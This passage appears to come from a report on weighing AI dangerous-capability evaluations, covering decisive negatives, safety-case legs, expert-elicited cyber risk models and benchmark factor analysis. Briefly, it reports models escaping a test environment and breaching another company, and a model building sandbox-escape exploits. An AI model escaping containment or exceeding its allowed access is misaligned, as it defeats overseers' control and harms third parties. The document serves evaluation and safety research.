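The evidence behind OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra is an example of such a case. The perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't meet the second condition on its own, because memory may explain part of it. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports results on a newer version of the test, which contains 20 recent flaws in V8. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack on a hardened browser that escaped its sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of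 the computer) and ran commands on the machine. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. A model can't remember a flaw that nobody has published, and a working attack is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. OpenAI concluded from all the evidence together that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Even here, someone had to judge that the demonstration was representative. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the demonstration covered two, a browser and an operating system. The gap seems small, because both are among the best-defended software in common use.

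An earlier dispute was about this kind of gap. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that several experts thought the incident met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, called this the plain reading. But he noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that a more severe class of flaw, such as one giving control of the core of an operating system, might be needed. No one disputed that the models had carried out the attack, only whether it was the task that the threshold describes. A vague threshold can leave that question open even after a real attack.

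### When a lone negative is decisive

A negative result can override any number of positive ones if the model lacks the ability to complete a bottleneck step. For this to hold, the harmful task must be impossible without that step, the elicitation must have been good enough to bring out the ability if it existed, and the user must have no other way to complete the step. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it calls some of Claude Mythos 5.1's weaknesses "disqualifying".

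In an invented example, an evaluator has found that an AI model can do nine of the ten steps in an attack and thinks there is an even chance that it can do the tenth. If a test of the tenth step is negative, there is still a 29% chance that the model can do it, assuming the same error rates and chance of a broken set-up as in the ten-test model. Five independent negative runs on a set-up known to work would reduce this to 0.4%. But if there is a 20% chance that the user can do the step without the model, the chance that the route is open stays above 20%, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

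A step is a bottleneck only if every route to the harm requires it, and evaluators may not have thought of every route. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this problem will grow, because models learn from different material than people do and may find routes that no human would consider. Their example is a language model also trained on genomic data, which might identify biological threats that experts miss.

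The standard for elicitation depends on who might misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that to rule out misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state with specialists and money. A negative result could therefore be decisive for a threshold about novices but inconclusive for one about well-resourced teams. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an argument that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. It requires developers to justify separately that the chosen tasks are good indicators of the real ability and that the testing was sufficient to show that the model can't do them.

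Elicitation also improves after the test, so a decisive negative result can stop being true, while a sound positive result for the same model remains true. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, but it is hard to rule out that better tools built around it could later make it dangerous. The paper proposes a large margin of safety, so that the model fails tasks much easier than the harmful one. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on ability.

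The user's own resources are the easiest condition to overlook, because the test involves only the model. A model that can't troubleshoot a laboratory procedure may be useless to a novice but still very useful to a team with a skilled technician. A user can also turn to a second model or specialist software for the step the first model can't do.

### Tests that can decide in only one direction

Anthropic's term "necessary but insufficient" describes tests whose positive and negative results should carry very different weight. Suppose every capable model can do a task, but so can 40% of incapable models. A positive result then multiplies the odds of the capability by at most 2.5, while a negative result under perfect elicitation rules the capability out. As models improve and nearly all of them can do the task, a positive result provides almost no evidence of the capability.

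Some tests have the opposite pattern. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about evaluations he helped develop at Anthropic, Duvenaud observes that it is easy to invent a task that would be frightening if a model could do it, such as guessing a password by looking at someone. Failing at it doesn't show that the model is harmless. A suite of such tests could find danger but could never provide much assurance, and a suite of necessary but insufficient indicators would have the reverse problem. Only a test of the whole harmful task could establish either danger or safety, and developers can't run that test in biology.

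Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using positive results as early warnings. Developers choose a group of evaluations and set a condition on the results that a model should meet well enough before the dangerous capability threshold to leave time to prepare safeguards. A positive result isn't meant to show that the model is already dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart object that the warning signs might appear at the same time as the danger, for instance if one underlying improvement produces both.

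### Tests ordered by difficulty and routes to harm

Counting positives is especially misleading when the tests range from easy to hard. If a model succeeds at the four easiest tasks and fails the other six, all ten results are consistent with a single limit on its ability, even though the count makes them look mixed. The count also depends on how many easy tasks the developer happened to include.

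Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* offers a better method. Testers run several evaluations at each level of difficulty, plot the success rate against difficulty, and define the model's capability level as the difficulty at which the curve falls to a chosen rate, such as 10%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time is useful to an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed, because 22 independent attempts at that rate give a 90% chance of at least one success.

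The ladder also helps testers judge a surprising result. If a model succeeds at a very hard task after failing at easier ones, testers should suspect that it memorized the answer or found a loophole. They should also check whether the ladder's tasks are in the right order, because tasks that are hard for people are sometimes easy for models.

Irregular combines two of the four rules to translate capability levels into risk. A threat can usually be carried out with any of several combinations of abilities, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one of them. In Irregular's example, a model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to a fully autonomous attack on a large company's network, but adding even basic knowledge of exploitation and of moving between machines changes the risk dramatically. A single positive result therefore establishes the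 risk if it completes a combination, and a single negative result rules it out if every combination requires the missing ability.

This is the right structure, but its thresholds are hard to set. Duvenaud says his team tried to define danger as a certain level of hacking plus certain levels of planning and social engineering, but the definition became "really a big mess" that they couldn't defend. Near misses make setting thresholds harder. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component might reach the required level by learning from material in its prompt, so several narrow failures don't firmly rule out the dangerous capability.

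### When one kind of error costs more

A developer can make two mistakes: missing a real capability or applying safeguards that weren't needed. If missing the capability is worse, caution is justified at a lower probability. The developer should apply the safeguards when

odds that the model is capable > cost of needless safeguards / cost of a missed capability

To justify extra safeguards, the probability that the AI model is capable has to exceed 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 9.1% if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and about 1% if it is a hundred times as bad. In the ten-test model, ten negative results leave a 5.7% chance that the AI model is capable. Given that estimate, a developer who considers a miss ten times as bad would release the AI model without extra safeguards, while one who considers it a hundred times as bad would add them.

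In veterinary medicine, the choice of rule depends on which error would be worse. Ohio State University's *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel* recommends the any-positive rule, under which an animal counts as healthy only if every test is negative, when missing a disease would have serious consequences. Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series* gives eradication programmes as a case where missing an infection is the worse error, and recommends requiring repeated positives when a false alarm would be worse.

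The shortcut can go wrong, however, because it counts positives but doesn't account for how strong they are. One positive and nine negatives on a shared set-up trigger the any-positive rule, even though the chance that the model is capable is only 0.009%. Safeguards would then be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 11,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Ten negatives don't trigger the rule, although they leave a much higher risk. It is better to estimate the probability first, however roughly, and then weigh how bad each error would be.

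### Precaution, and the problem of permanent alarms

Some precautions that developers have adopted apply when they can't rule out a capability, without waiting to show that it is present. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet the new controls. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra was at that level. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have been developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

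One success doesn't show that the policy is well calibrated, and caution has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it warns that the extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

The main objection to the any-positive rule is that a large enough suite will almost always trigger safeguards. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate and errors are independent, the rule wrongly flags 40% of incapable models after ten tests, 64% after twenty and 92% after fifty. The rule would also give developers a reason to run fewer tests.

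Toxicologists encountered this problem when they screened chemicals for DNA damage that might cause cancer. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that a group of three laboratory tests detected 93% of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents, but about 80% of 177 harmless chemicals also tested positive at least once. A positive result on at least one test therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which is almost no evidence. *Assessment of the three-test genetic toxicology battery for groundwater metabolites* (Fowler, Bearzatto and colleagues, 2024) reports that many regulators have since dropped the third test. In its collection of 18 agricultural materials, the third test repeatedly gave positive results that follow-up studies in animals did not confirm. Most of the authors work in the pesticide industry, and they asked companies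 for cases where that test had been positive or equivocal, so the collection can't show how often it is wrong in general. The earlier figures don't come from cases selected this way.

Stricter tests would reduce false alarms. If each of ten tests has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the suite can't wrongly flag more than 5% of incapable models, however the errors are related. But stricter tests also miss more capable models. Adding a second stage avoids some of that loss. If every positive from the original ten tests leads to an expert assessment with a 5% false-positive rate, 90% sensitivity and independent errors, the final false-alarm rate falls from 40% to 2%, and the two stages together still detect 90% of capable models.

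OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly divides testing between frequent automated evaluations and expert-led "deep dives". In any two-stage process, as Fanshawe and colleagues explain, a case missed at the first stage never reaches the second. If silent refusals make every automated test negative, a developer who follows up only positive results will never start the expert assessment that could reveal the problem. Some expert assessments should therefore follow negative results.

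None of this helps when alarms persist because the tests are too easy. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. It applied safeguards as a precaution and found that, because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

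In that zone, the conclusion stays at "cannot rule out", and further results from the same tests can't change it. Permanent safeguards may still be the right choice if their burden is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and Anthropic says the burden of the ones it adopted was reasonable. It doubts that the burden will stay reasonable at higher levels, where one company might be unable to put some safeguards in place alone. At those levels, a developer would need evidence strong enough to rule out a dangerous capability, as well as to raise concern about one.

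## Safety arguments and risk models that combine unlike evidence

Ruling out a dangerous capability usually takes several kinds of evidence, such as automated tests, expert assessments and an uplift trial, and a developer can't add these up as if they were scores on similar tasks. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long had the same problem. They present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and often support one claim with two separate lines of argument, called legs. Risk analysts instead break a possible disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. Both methods work only if someone states how the pieces of evidence depend on each other.

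### Two legs that share a doubt

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) explain why adding a second line of argument, or leg, can raise confidence more than extending the first. If a protection system completes 4,603 test runs without failing, and the tests represent real use, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. If they are only 99% sure that the tests represent real use, their doubt about that failure rate could be as high as 2%, and under the same cautious assumptions further testing can't bring that limit below 1%. A second leg that doesn't depend on the tests being representative could lower it further. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if their doubts multiply, so that two legs giving 90% confidence each would give 99% together, but they expect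 real legs to fall short of this.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a mathematical model to study how much confidence a second leg adds. The claim is again that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands.

In the testing leg, engineers run the system n times and see no failures. An oracle determines whether each output is correct. If the oracle is correct, a system that fails each test with probability s passes all n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If the oracle is incorrect, the worst-case assumption in the model is that every system appears to pass.

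In the verification leg, engineers prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. If the specification is correct, a flawless system usually passes and a flawed one usually doesn't. If it is incorrect, every system again passes under the model's assumptions.

A Bayesian network combines the two legs. It is a diagram with an arrow from each uncertain quantity to the quantities that depend directly on it. Whether the specification is correct affects the oracle, the system's failure rate and the verification result. The failure rate affects both the verification result and the test result, and the oracle also affects the test result. An expert supplies the probability of each quantity given the quantities with arrows into it, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the claim after both legs succeed.

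The most important input is how likely the specification and the oracle are to be wrong together. In one set of examples, each is 80% likely to be correct and the system gets through 4,602 tests. Littlewood and Wright give the figures for a correlation of 0.375, and the other rows follow from their formula with the same inputs:

| Correlation between specification and oracle | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
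|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.375 | 12.3% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.625 | 12.3% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

With no correlation, adding verification to testing halves the doubt. At a correlation of 0.375 it removes about a sixth of the doubt, and above about 0.63 it increases it. Doubt can increase because a system is certain to pass verification against an incorrect specification but has only a 50% chance of passing against a correct one, so a successful verification doubles the odds that the specification is wrong. If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is, the clean test results also become less believable.

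Littlewood and Wright suggest that correlations high enough for this may be implausible. That seems reasonable for an oracle and a specification, which are different things. But in a suite of capability evaluations, an automated test and an expert assessment can rest on the same assumption, such as one about how an attacker would proceed.

The paper's main example of a successful second leg is more encouraging. Each leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. But this result depends on the odd assumption that the oracle is right 38% of the time if the specification is correct and 71% of the time if it isn't. Those figures follow from the probabilities printed in the paper, which give a covariance of −0.075 between the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle. The paper states the covariance as 0.075, but only the printed probabilities reproduce the 4.5%. If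 the correctness of the oracle were independent of that of the specification and nothing else changed, the remaining doubt would be 6.9%. With a covariance of +0.075, it would be 9.1%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that engineers who know where one leg of an argument is weak may be able to design a second that avoids the weakness, and that the pair could then give more confidence than independent legs would. This takes deliberate design, so a developer shouldn't assume it of two tests chosen for other reasons.

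### When good news lowers confidence

The same model can produce a much larger reversal. In another example, an expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. On its own, successful verification would raise this to 96.6%, while 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both, the expert is only 96.7% confident, so adding successful verification to the test results multiplies the remaining doubt by almost 90.

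This happens because the expert is almost certain that the specification is correct but thinks there is only a 1% chance that the system is flawless. A flawed system has about a 5 in a million chance of passing against a correct specification, so the expert expects the verification to fail. Success is nearly 120 times as probable if the specification is wrong, so when the verification succeeds, the probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.03% to 3.9%.

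Verification therefore removes the original 20% doubt about the system but adds a 3.4% doubt, because a system built to a wrong specification is probably unreliable. This helps an expert with no test results. An expert who has already seen 10,006 clean tests has almost none of the original doubt left to remove, so the new doubt outweighs the benefit. The tests can't remove the new doubt either, because this expert believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle.

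Littlewood and Wright found the example by numerical search, and they accept that some of its inputs look unrealistic. They leave open whether real experts' beliefs about real systems would ever have this effect. They found no case in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, and they prove that this can't happen if the claim is that the system never fails. The smaller reversal in the table needs much less extreme inputs, but it needs a strong correlation.

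### Dependent subclaims in Assurance 2.0

A full safety case can contain dozens of claims, and building a network for all of them would take a lot of work. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, estimates confidence one step at a time. Whoever writes the case divides the main claim into subclaims until each rests on evidence. Each step can also have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid, for example that the subclaims cover every hazard. Reviewers assign probabilities only after checking the argument for flaws and judging it logically sound.

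Earlier versions of the method either multiplied the confidence in the subclaims or added up the doubts. Adding the doubts is safe under any dependence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), the authors no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the resulting confidence falls at every level of the argument almost regardless of how the argument works. They now choose a rule according to how the subclaims support the claim. Their example has three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

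| How the subclaims support the claim | Rule | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| All are needed, each builds on the last | Product of the conditional confidences | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, complete overlap | The highest confidence | 90% |
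| Each supports the whole claim, independent doubts | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

In the weighted average, each percentage is the confidence in one subclaim's own part of the risk, and the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%. For the rule in which each subclaim builds on the last, the example assumes 89% confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 95% confidence in the third if the first two are true.

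With the same three starting figures, the remaining doubt can range from 0.3% to 45%, depending on how the subclaims relate. An evaluator would gain little by refining an estimate from 85% to 87% before determining that relationship.

Dependence also strengthens some arguments and weakens others. If three subclaims each have 90% confidence and any one of them is enough, confidence in the conclusion is 99.9% when they are independent and 90% when they are completely dependent. If all three are needed, it is 72.9% when they are independent and 90% when they are completely dependent. A developer who says only that two results are correlated hasn't said whether the correlation makes the conclusion stronger or weaker.

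Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying different assumptions when two lines of evidence support the same claim and their overlap is unknown. Two subclaims with 49% confidence each would give 74% confidence in the claim if they were independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98% depending on the overlap. The choice of assumption matters less when each subclaim is already strong.

Their treatment of doubt about independence is less convincing. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and automated code analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence in the sideclaim that the two are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although by their own rule for overlapping evidence the combined confidence can't fall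 below 95%. Using 95% for the case where independence fails would give about 99%.

When the dependencies in a step are more complicated, they recommend using a Bayesian network for that step, like the one for testing and verification. Someone has to draw the network by hand, because an ordinary safety case doesn't record which subclaims share a cause of error.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two researchers at NASA, object that when a method averages confidence, the result depends on how the author divides the argument. Two equally weighted subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author replaces the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the example is contrived, because real risks divide naturally into parts and the smaller subclaims would each deserve less confidence. That reply is weaker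 for capability evaluations, where the number of tests on a topic may reflect how easy they were to build. The weights would have to reflect how important each part of the risk is, not how many tests cover it.

### A cyber safety case and the penalty for thoroughness

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the older rules of Assurance 2.0 to the 2024 template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. They worked through one small part of the template, about novel attacks that testers might not foresee. The claim is that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the developer removes the model within another day.

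For illustration, they assumed that the evidence gave 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in these subclaims, and they added some doubt about each sideclaim. Multiplying the confidence levels gave about 20% confidence in the overall claim. Subtracting the total doubt from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. Because the inputs were invented, neither result measures any actual developer's readiness.

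A second calculation doesn't depend on those inputs. The fragment has seven components, counting the sideclaims, and reaching 95% overall confidence requires about 99.3% confidence in each. This figure is almost the same under both rules. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be extremely hard to justify for any of the claims, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

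A more thorough argument can score lower for the same reason. Under either rule, each additional uncertain claim reduces the total. Suppose one developer lists ten necessary conditions and is 99% confident in each, which gives 90% if they are independent. Another lists those ten and ten more that the same argument needs, with equal confidence in each, which gives 82%. The argument is the same in both cases, and the first developer's score is higher only because leaving out ten conditions amounts to treating them as certain.

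A reader who compares only the final figures would therefore favour the less careful case. In earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby allowed the figure to be raised manually when an argument proceeds by smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues point out that this makes the result more subjective and harder to reproduce. They still think estimating the probabilities is useful, because it can lead to improvements in the case even if nobody trusts the final number.

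They also question the assumption that the subclaims are independent. The same budget and staff may support monitoring, updating and removal, and the decision to remove a model depends on what monitoring finds. Bloomfield and Rushby later returned to this example and concluded that multiplication was correct because each subclaim is implicitly conditional on the one before, since the developer can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected. If an expert estimates the chance of timely removal given that the first two steps have worked, the product is exact and needs no assumption of independence. If the expert instead estimates how often each procedure works in general, those estimates would still need correcting for the shared staff and budget.

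### From a benchmark score to the probability of harm

A safety case like this one tries to establish that harm is unlikely. A risk model describes how the harm would happen and puts numbers on it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, connected one test to one step of such a model. In their scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing emails to break into a company in the S&P 500, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The model has six components:

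- the number of groups that might try
- the number of attempts each makes in a year
- the probability that phishing succeeds
- the probability that the group then develops and deploys working malware
- the probability that it then achieves its objectives
- the damage from a successful attack

Multiplying the six gives the expected damage per year. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the estimates can allow for one form of dependence between steps, which is that a group skilled enough to get past the first may also be better at the second.

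The study covered only the malware step. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance that this step would succeed without help from a language model. To estimate how a model would change that chance, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises that lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five exercises relevant to malware, which had taken the fastest teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that exercise were the hardest the model could solve.

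The researchers invited twenty experts and eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left halfway through. The remaining seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two of them because of a misunderstanding, which left five estimates for the harder exercises. The workshop lasted two hours. The experts had fifteen minutes for each exercise to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise their answer.

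They estimated that the leading models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the probability of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If nothing else in the scenario changed, expected damage would rise by 20% to 40% in the first case and by 60% to 160% in the second.

The estimates didn't rise steadily with difficulty. Among the five experts who stayed to the end, the average estimate was 36% for an exercise that took the fastest team 42 minutes and 35% for one that took about two hours. One of them considered the longer exercise more tedious but less creative, and so less relevant to malware. Solving time therefore seems an imperfect measure of what a model could contribute to an attack. The order of the exercises may also have affected the results, because some participants said seeing harder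 and harder exercises inclined them to raise their estimates each time.

The mapping also gives every model that saturates Cybench the same range of 40% to 65%, even if some barely complete the exercises and others could do far more.

### Five experts and two opinions

That range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought that few people know how to use a model effectively. For the fourth exercise, the three remaining members of Group A gave final estimates of 60%, 55% and 60%, and the two in Group B both gave 33%.

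Before the discussion, Group A's estimates for that exercise were 55%, 40% and 60%. They moved closer together without any new test results. To guard against shared opinions, the researchers had placed colleagues from the same organisation in different groups, didn't ask for a consensus, and combined the final estimates mathematically. But discussion can still make a group's estimates dependent on one another, even as it clears up misunderstandings.

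The average of the five estimates is 48%, and its standard error would be about 6 percentage points if they were independent. If each group counts as one opinion, the average is 46% and the standard error more than doubles to about 13 points, though this figure is rough because it comes from only two observations. Murray and colleagues sensibly publish the two groups' results separately and treat Group B's as a conservative estimate. Nobody in the final round gave an answer close to the combined average, which a reader could not tell from the average alone.

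### One benchmark behind several steps

The malware study gives one component of the risk model an indicator, a test result that changes the estimate for that component. Murray and colleagues propose extending the method to other steps, and would eventually like each step to have an evaluation that closely resembles the real task. Analysts could represent the resulting model as a Bayesian network, with an arrow from each test to the component it informs. Until suitable tests exist for every step, they may have to use one benchmark to estimate several components.

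The two groups' disagreement shows what could go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst uses the fourth Cybench exercise to estimate all three probabilities in the attack. Assume also that Group A would estimate 58% for every step and Group B 33%, and that the analyst thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right.

If the analyst simulates each step separately, choosing a group at random every time, the average probability of completing all three steps is 9.5%. Three-quarters of the simulations mix the two groups' opinions within one attack, giving a result of either 6.4% or 11.2%. But the groups disagree about whether success in these exercises predicts success in real attacks, and whichever group is right for malware is probably right for the other steps too. If one group is right about all three steps, the probability is either 20% or 3.6%, depending on which group it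 is, with an average of 11.7%. Treating the errors as independent makes the estimate too low and makes it look more certain than it is.

A Bayesian network doesn't prevent this mistake automatically. If the analyst enters the benchmark score as a known fact and gives each component its own uncertainty, a misleading benchmark will distort every component, but the range around the final answer won't reflect the shared error. To include that uncertainty, the analyst has to add a variable for how well the benchmark predicts real-world ability, with arrows to every component that uses the score. The specification has the same role in Littlewood and Wright's network. Making each step conditional on the previous one doesn't solve the problem, because that describes how the attack unfolds but leaves out the possibility that the estimates could all be wrong together.

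The extra quantity would need a probability, which can't be estimated from more scores on the same benchmark. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag exercises won't resolve their experts' disagreement. They recommend combining evaluations whose weaknesses are independent, studying why experts disagree about what a test measures, and measuring the steps more directly with uplift trials.

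## What tables of benchmark scores show about overlap between tests

Murray and colleagues recommend combining tests whose weaknesses are independent. To follow this advice, a developer has to know which tests share weaknesses. The most plentiful data that seem relevant are published tables of benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers who analyse these tables find that models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on very different tests too. This is probably mostly because some models are better than others at nearly everything, so developers can learn little from it about whether the tests share weaknesses.

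### From a table of scores to a general factor

In an invented example, five models take four tests:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Biology questions | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

Coding scores correlate at 0.9 with maths and 0.8 with biology, and maths and biology correlate at 0.6. Scores on the visual puzzles have almost no correlation with the rest (between −0.1 and 0.1).

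Principal component analysis summarises such a table. The analyst rescales the columns to have the same spread, then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Here it explains 63% of the variation in the table, with similar weights for coding, maths and biology and almost none for the visual puzzles. A second component, consisting almost entirely of the visual puzzles, explains another 26%. Without the visual puzzles, the first component would explain 85%, so the figure depends heavily on which tests are in the table.

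Factor analysis divides each rescaled score into two parts:

score = loading × factor + part specific to the test

In factor analysis, the factor is a quantity that each model has to some degree, and a test's loading measures how strongly the test depends on it. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variation that the factor explains, so a factor with a loading of 0.8 explains 64%. The specific part contains any skill that only this test requires, together with the test's errors. Principal component analysis doesn't separate out a specific part, so the peculiarities of individual tests can affect its components. Either method can produce several dimensions, and researchers call one of them a general factor if it accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

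### One factor or several

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. A standard check against random data supported keeping only one factor. That factor explained 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. At a loading of 0.76, the factor still leaves 42% of the variation in a benchmark's scores unexplained.

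In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied principal component analysis to a main table of 19 models and five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variation, a still larger share. But in his wider collection, the coding test HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro had a correlation of only 0.04, and he suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent.

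The correlation of 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval is weak evidence that the two tests are independent. Krakauer accepted pairs of tests with as few as five models in common, and at that size the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.87 to 0.89. MMLU-Pro is also newer and has no scores for early models, and later models' HumanEval scores may be bunched near the top, which would lower the correlation.

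*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews two earlier studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between tests across 29 models and settled on three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models, with a general factor that explained 66% of the variation.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, scored 60 models on 44 tasks and found more dimensions, keeping eight factors. They used a wider range of tasks than Haznitrama and colleagues and a different rule for when to stop adding factors, which included a target of explaining 85% of the variation. The number of factors is therefore partly the analyst's choice. The factors often cut across subject and format, so a developer assembling a suite can't reliably judge overlap from what the tests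 appear to be about. Two question-answering tests, GPQA and TriviaQA, depended mainly on different factors, while a summarising task and a mathematics task depended on the same one.

Epoch AI, a research institute, compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Kearns argues that tests of the same ability should correlate more with each other than with tests of other abilities. By that standard, the gap of 0.11 gives only modest support for treating the categories as separate abilities.

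Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from differences in release date. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that tables with few scores spread over many years produce higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer found that release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each of his five benchmarks. After he removed this trend, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, so a model that did unusually well for its date on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others.

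He also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. In a table of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four later models. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

### Shared ability is not shared error

None of these figures measures how often two tests are wrong together. Suppose that every score is the model's true ability plus an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between scores on two tests then depends on how much the models differ in ability, as well as on whether the errors are related:

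| Standard deviation of ability across models | Score correlation if errors are unrelated | Score correlation if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2 points | 0.14 | 0.57 |

Published tables usually resemble the first row because they cover models ranging from old and weak to new and strong. In that row, the two kinds of test look almost the same, and 19 models would be far too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.94 from one of 0.97. But if the tests' errors correlate at 0.5, ten tests provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

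An analyst who put the score correlation of 0.94 into the effective-number formula would count ten tests with unrelated errors as 1.1 tests instead of ten. The more accurate the tests were, the lower this number would be. Two perfect tests of the same ability would have a correlation of 1, so they would count as one test even though they have no errors to share.

The same mistake is easy to make with a first component. If K tests all correlate equally at r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance, which is one divided by the effective number of tests for the same r. Krakauer's first component explains 90%, but his five benchmarks would be worth 1.1 tests only if all 19 models had the same ability and their scores differed through error alone.

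Score correlations do show how well one test predicts another. If two tests nearly always rank models in the same order, a developer who wants only a ranking could drop one. But the developer might want to keep both when checking whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, because the second test could catch an accidental error in the first.

A fault that affects every model equally is even harder to find in a table of scores. If a missing tool took ten points off every model's score on every test, the correlations would stay the same, because a correlation depends only on how far each score is from the average. Every score could therefore understate what the model can do, which is the error that matters most for safety, and factor analysis would not reveal it.

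### Looking for the errors

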